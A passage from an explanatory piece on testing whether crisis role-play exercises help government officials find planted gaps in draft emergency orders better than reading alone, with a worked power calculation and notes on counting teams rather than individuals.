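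| Millrace cannot tell foreign users from Americans | One sentence in an annex | Players |
| The official who must answer Millrace's letter leaves at six, and the letter arrives at noon on Thursday with a deadline of midnight | A staff list and the letter | Players |

The facilitators don't know which gaps the designers planted, so they cannot steer players towards them. Outside markers score the lists without knowing which teams played. They also count false alarms, because a team that lists fifty problems will include some of the planted gaps by luck. The designers choose one gap in advance for the main test. If they tested all five separately at the 5% level and the tests were independent, they would have a 23% chance of at least one spurious success.

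Suppose that 30% of reading teams find the main gap, and that playing raises this to 60%. The designers want *80% power*, meaning that an experiment detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. They also want *5% significance*, meaning that if playing made no difference the test would wrongly report one only 5% of the time. The usual formula for the number of teams in each arm is

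*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*b* − *a*)²

Here *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.6, and *m* is their average, 0.45. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The first product is 1.96 × 0.704, or 1.38, and the second is 0.84 × 0.671, or 0.56. The square of their sum is about 3.78, and dividing by 0.09 gives 42 teams in each arm, or 84 teams and 504 officials in total. Fisher's exact test, which is stricter with small samples, would require about 49 teams in each arm.

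The sample in each arm should be counted as 42 teams rather than 252 people, because teammates share what they learn. Once one player says that the official leaves at six, the other five know it too, so the same entry on all six lists is one discovery. Researchers on role-play count in the same way, so Green's 933 role-players produced only 158 forecasts. If the designers recruited 42 people for each arm and treated them as independent, they would have only seven teams in each, and their chance of detecting the difference would fall from 80% to below 20%.

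The number of teams depends heavily on how much playing helps.

| Share of playing teams that find the gap, against 30% of reading teams | Teams in each arm | Officials in total |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 163 | 1,956 |
| 60% | 42 | 504 |
| 80% | 15 | 180 |

Lamparth and colleagues recruited 48 teams, so recruiting 84 would be ambitious but not unreasonable. A design that needs fewer teams would have each team read one file and play another, with the order and the file it plays chosen at random. If a team's success on one file doesn't predict its success on the other, about 45 teams in total would be enough. However, playing one crisis may change how a team reads the next file.

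Designers can plant only the gaps they think of, but the most valuable finding of a real exercise may be one nobody anticipated. The experiment also could not show whether officials know their actual powers, because the file contains the answers. It could show which kinds of gap are worth running an exercise to find. If reading teams found the missing end date as often as playing teams did, a ministry could have a few careful readers check its draft orders and hold exercises with ministers only for the gaps that readers miss.
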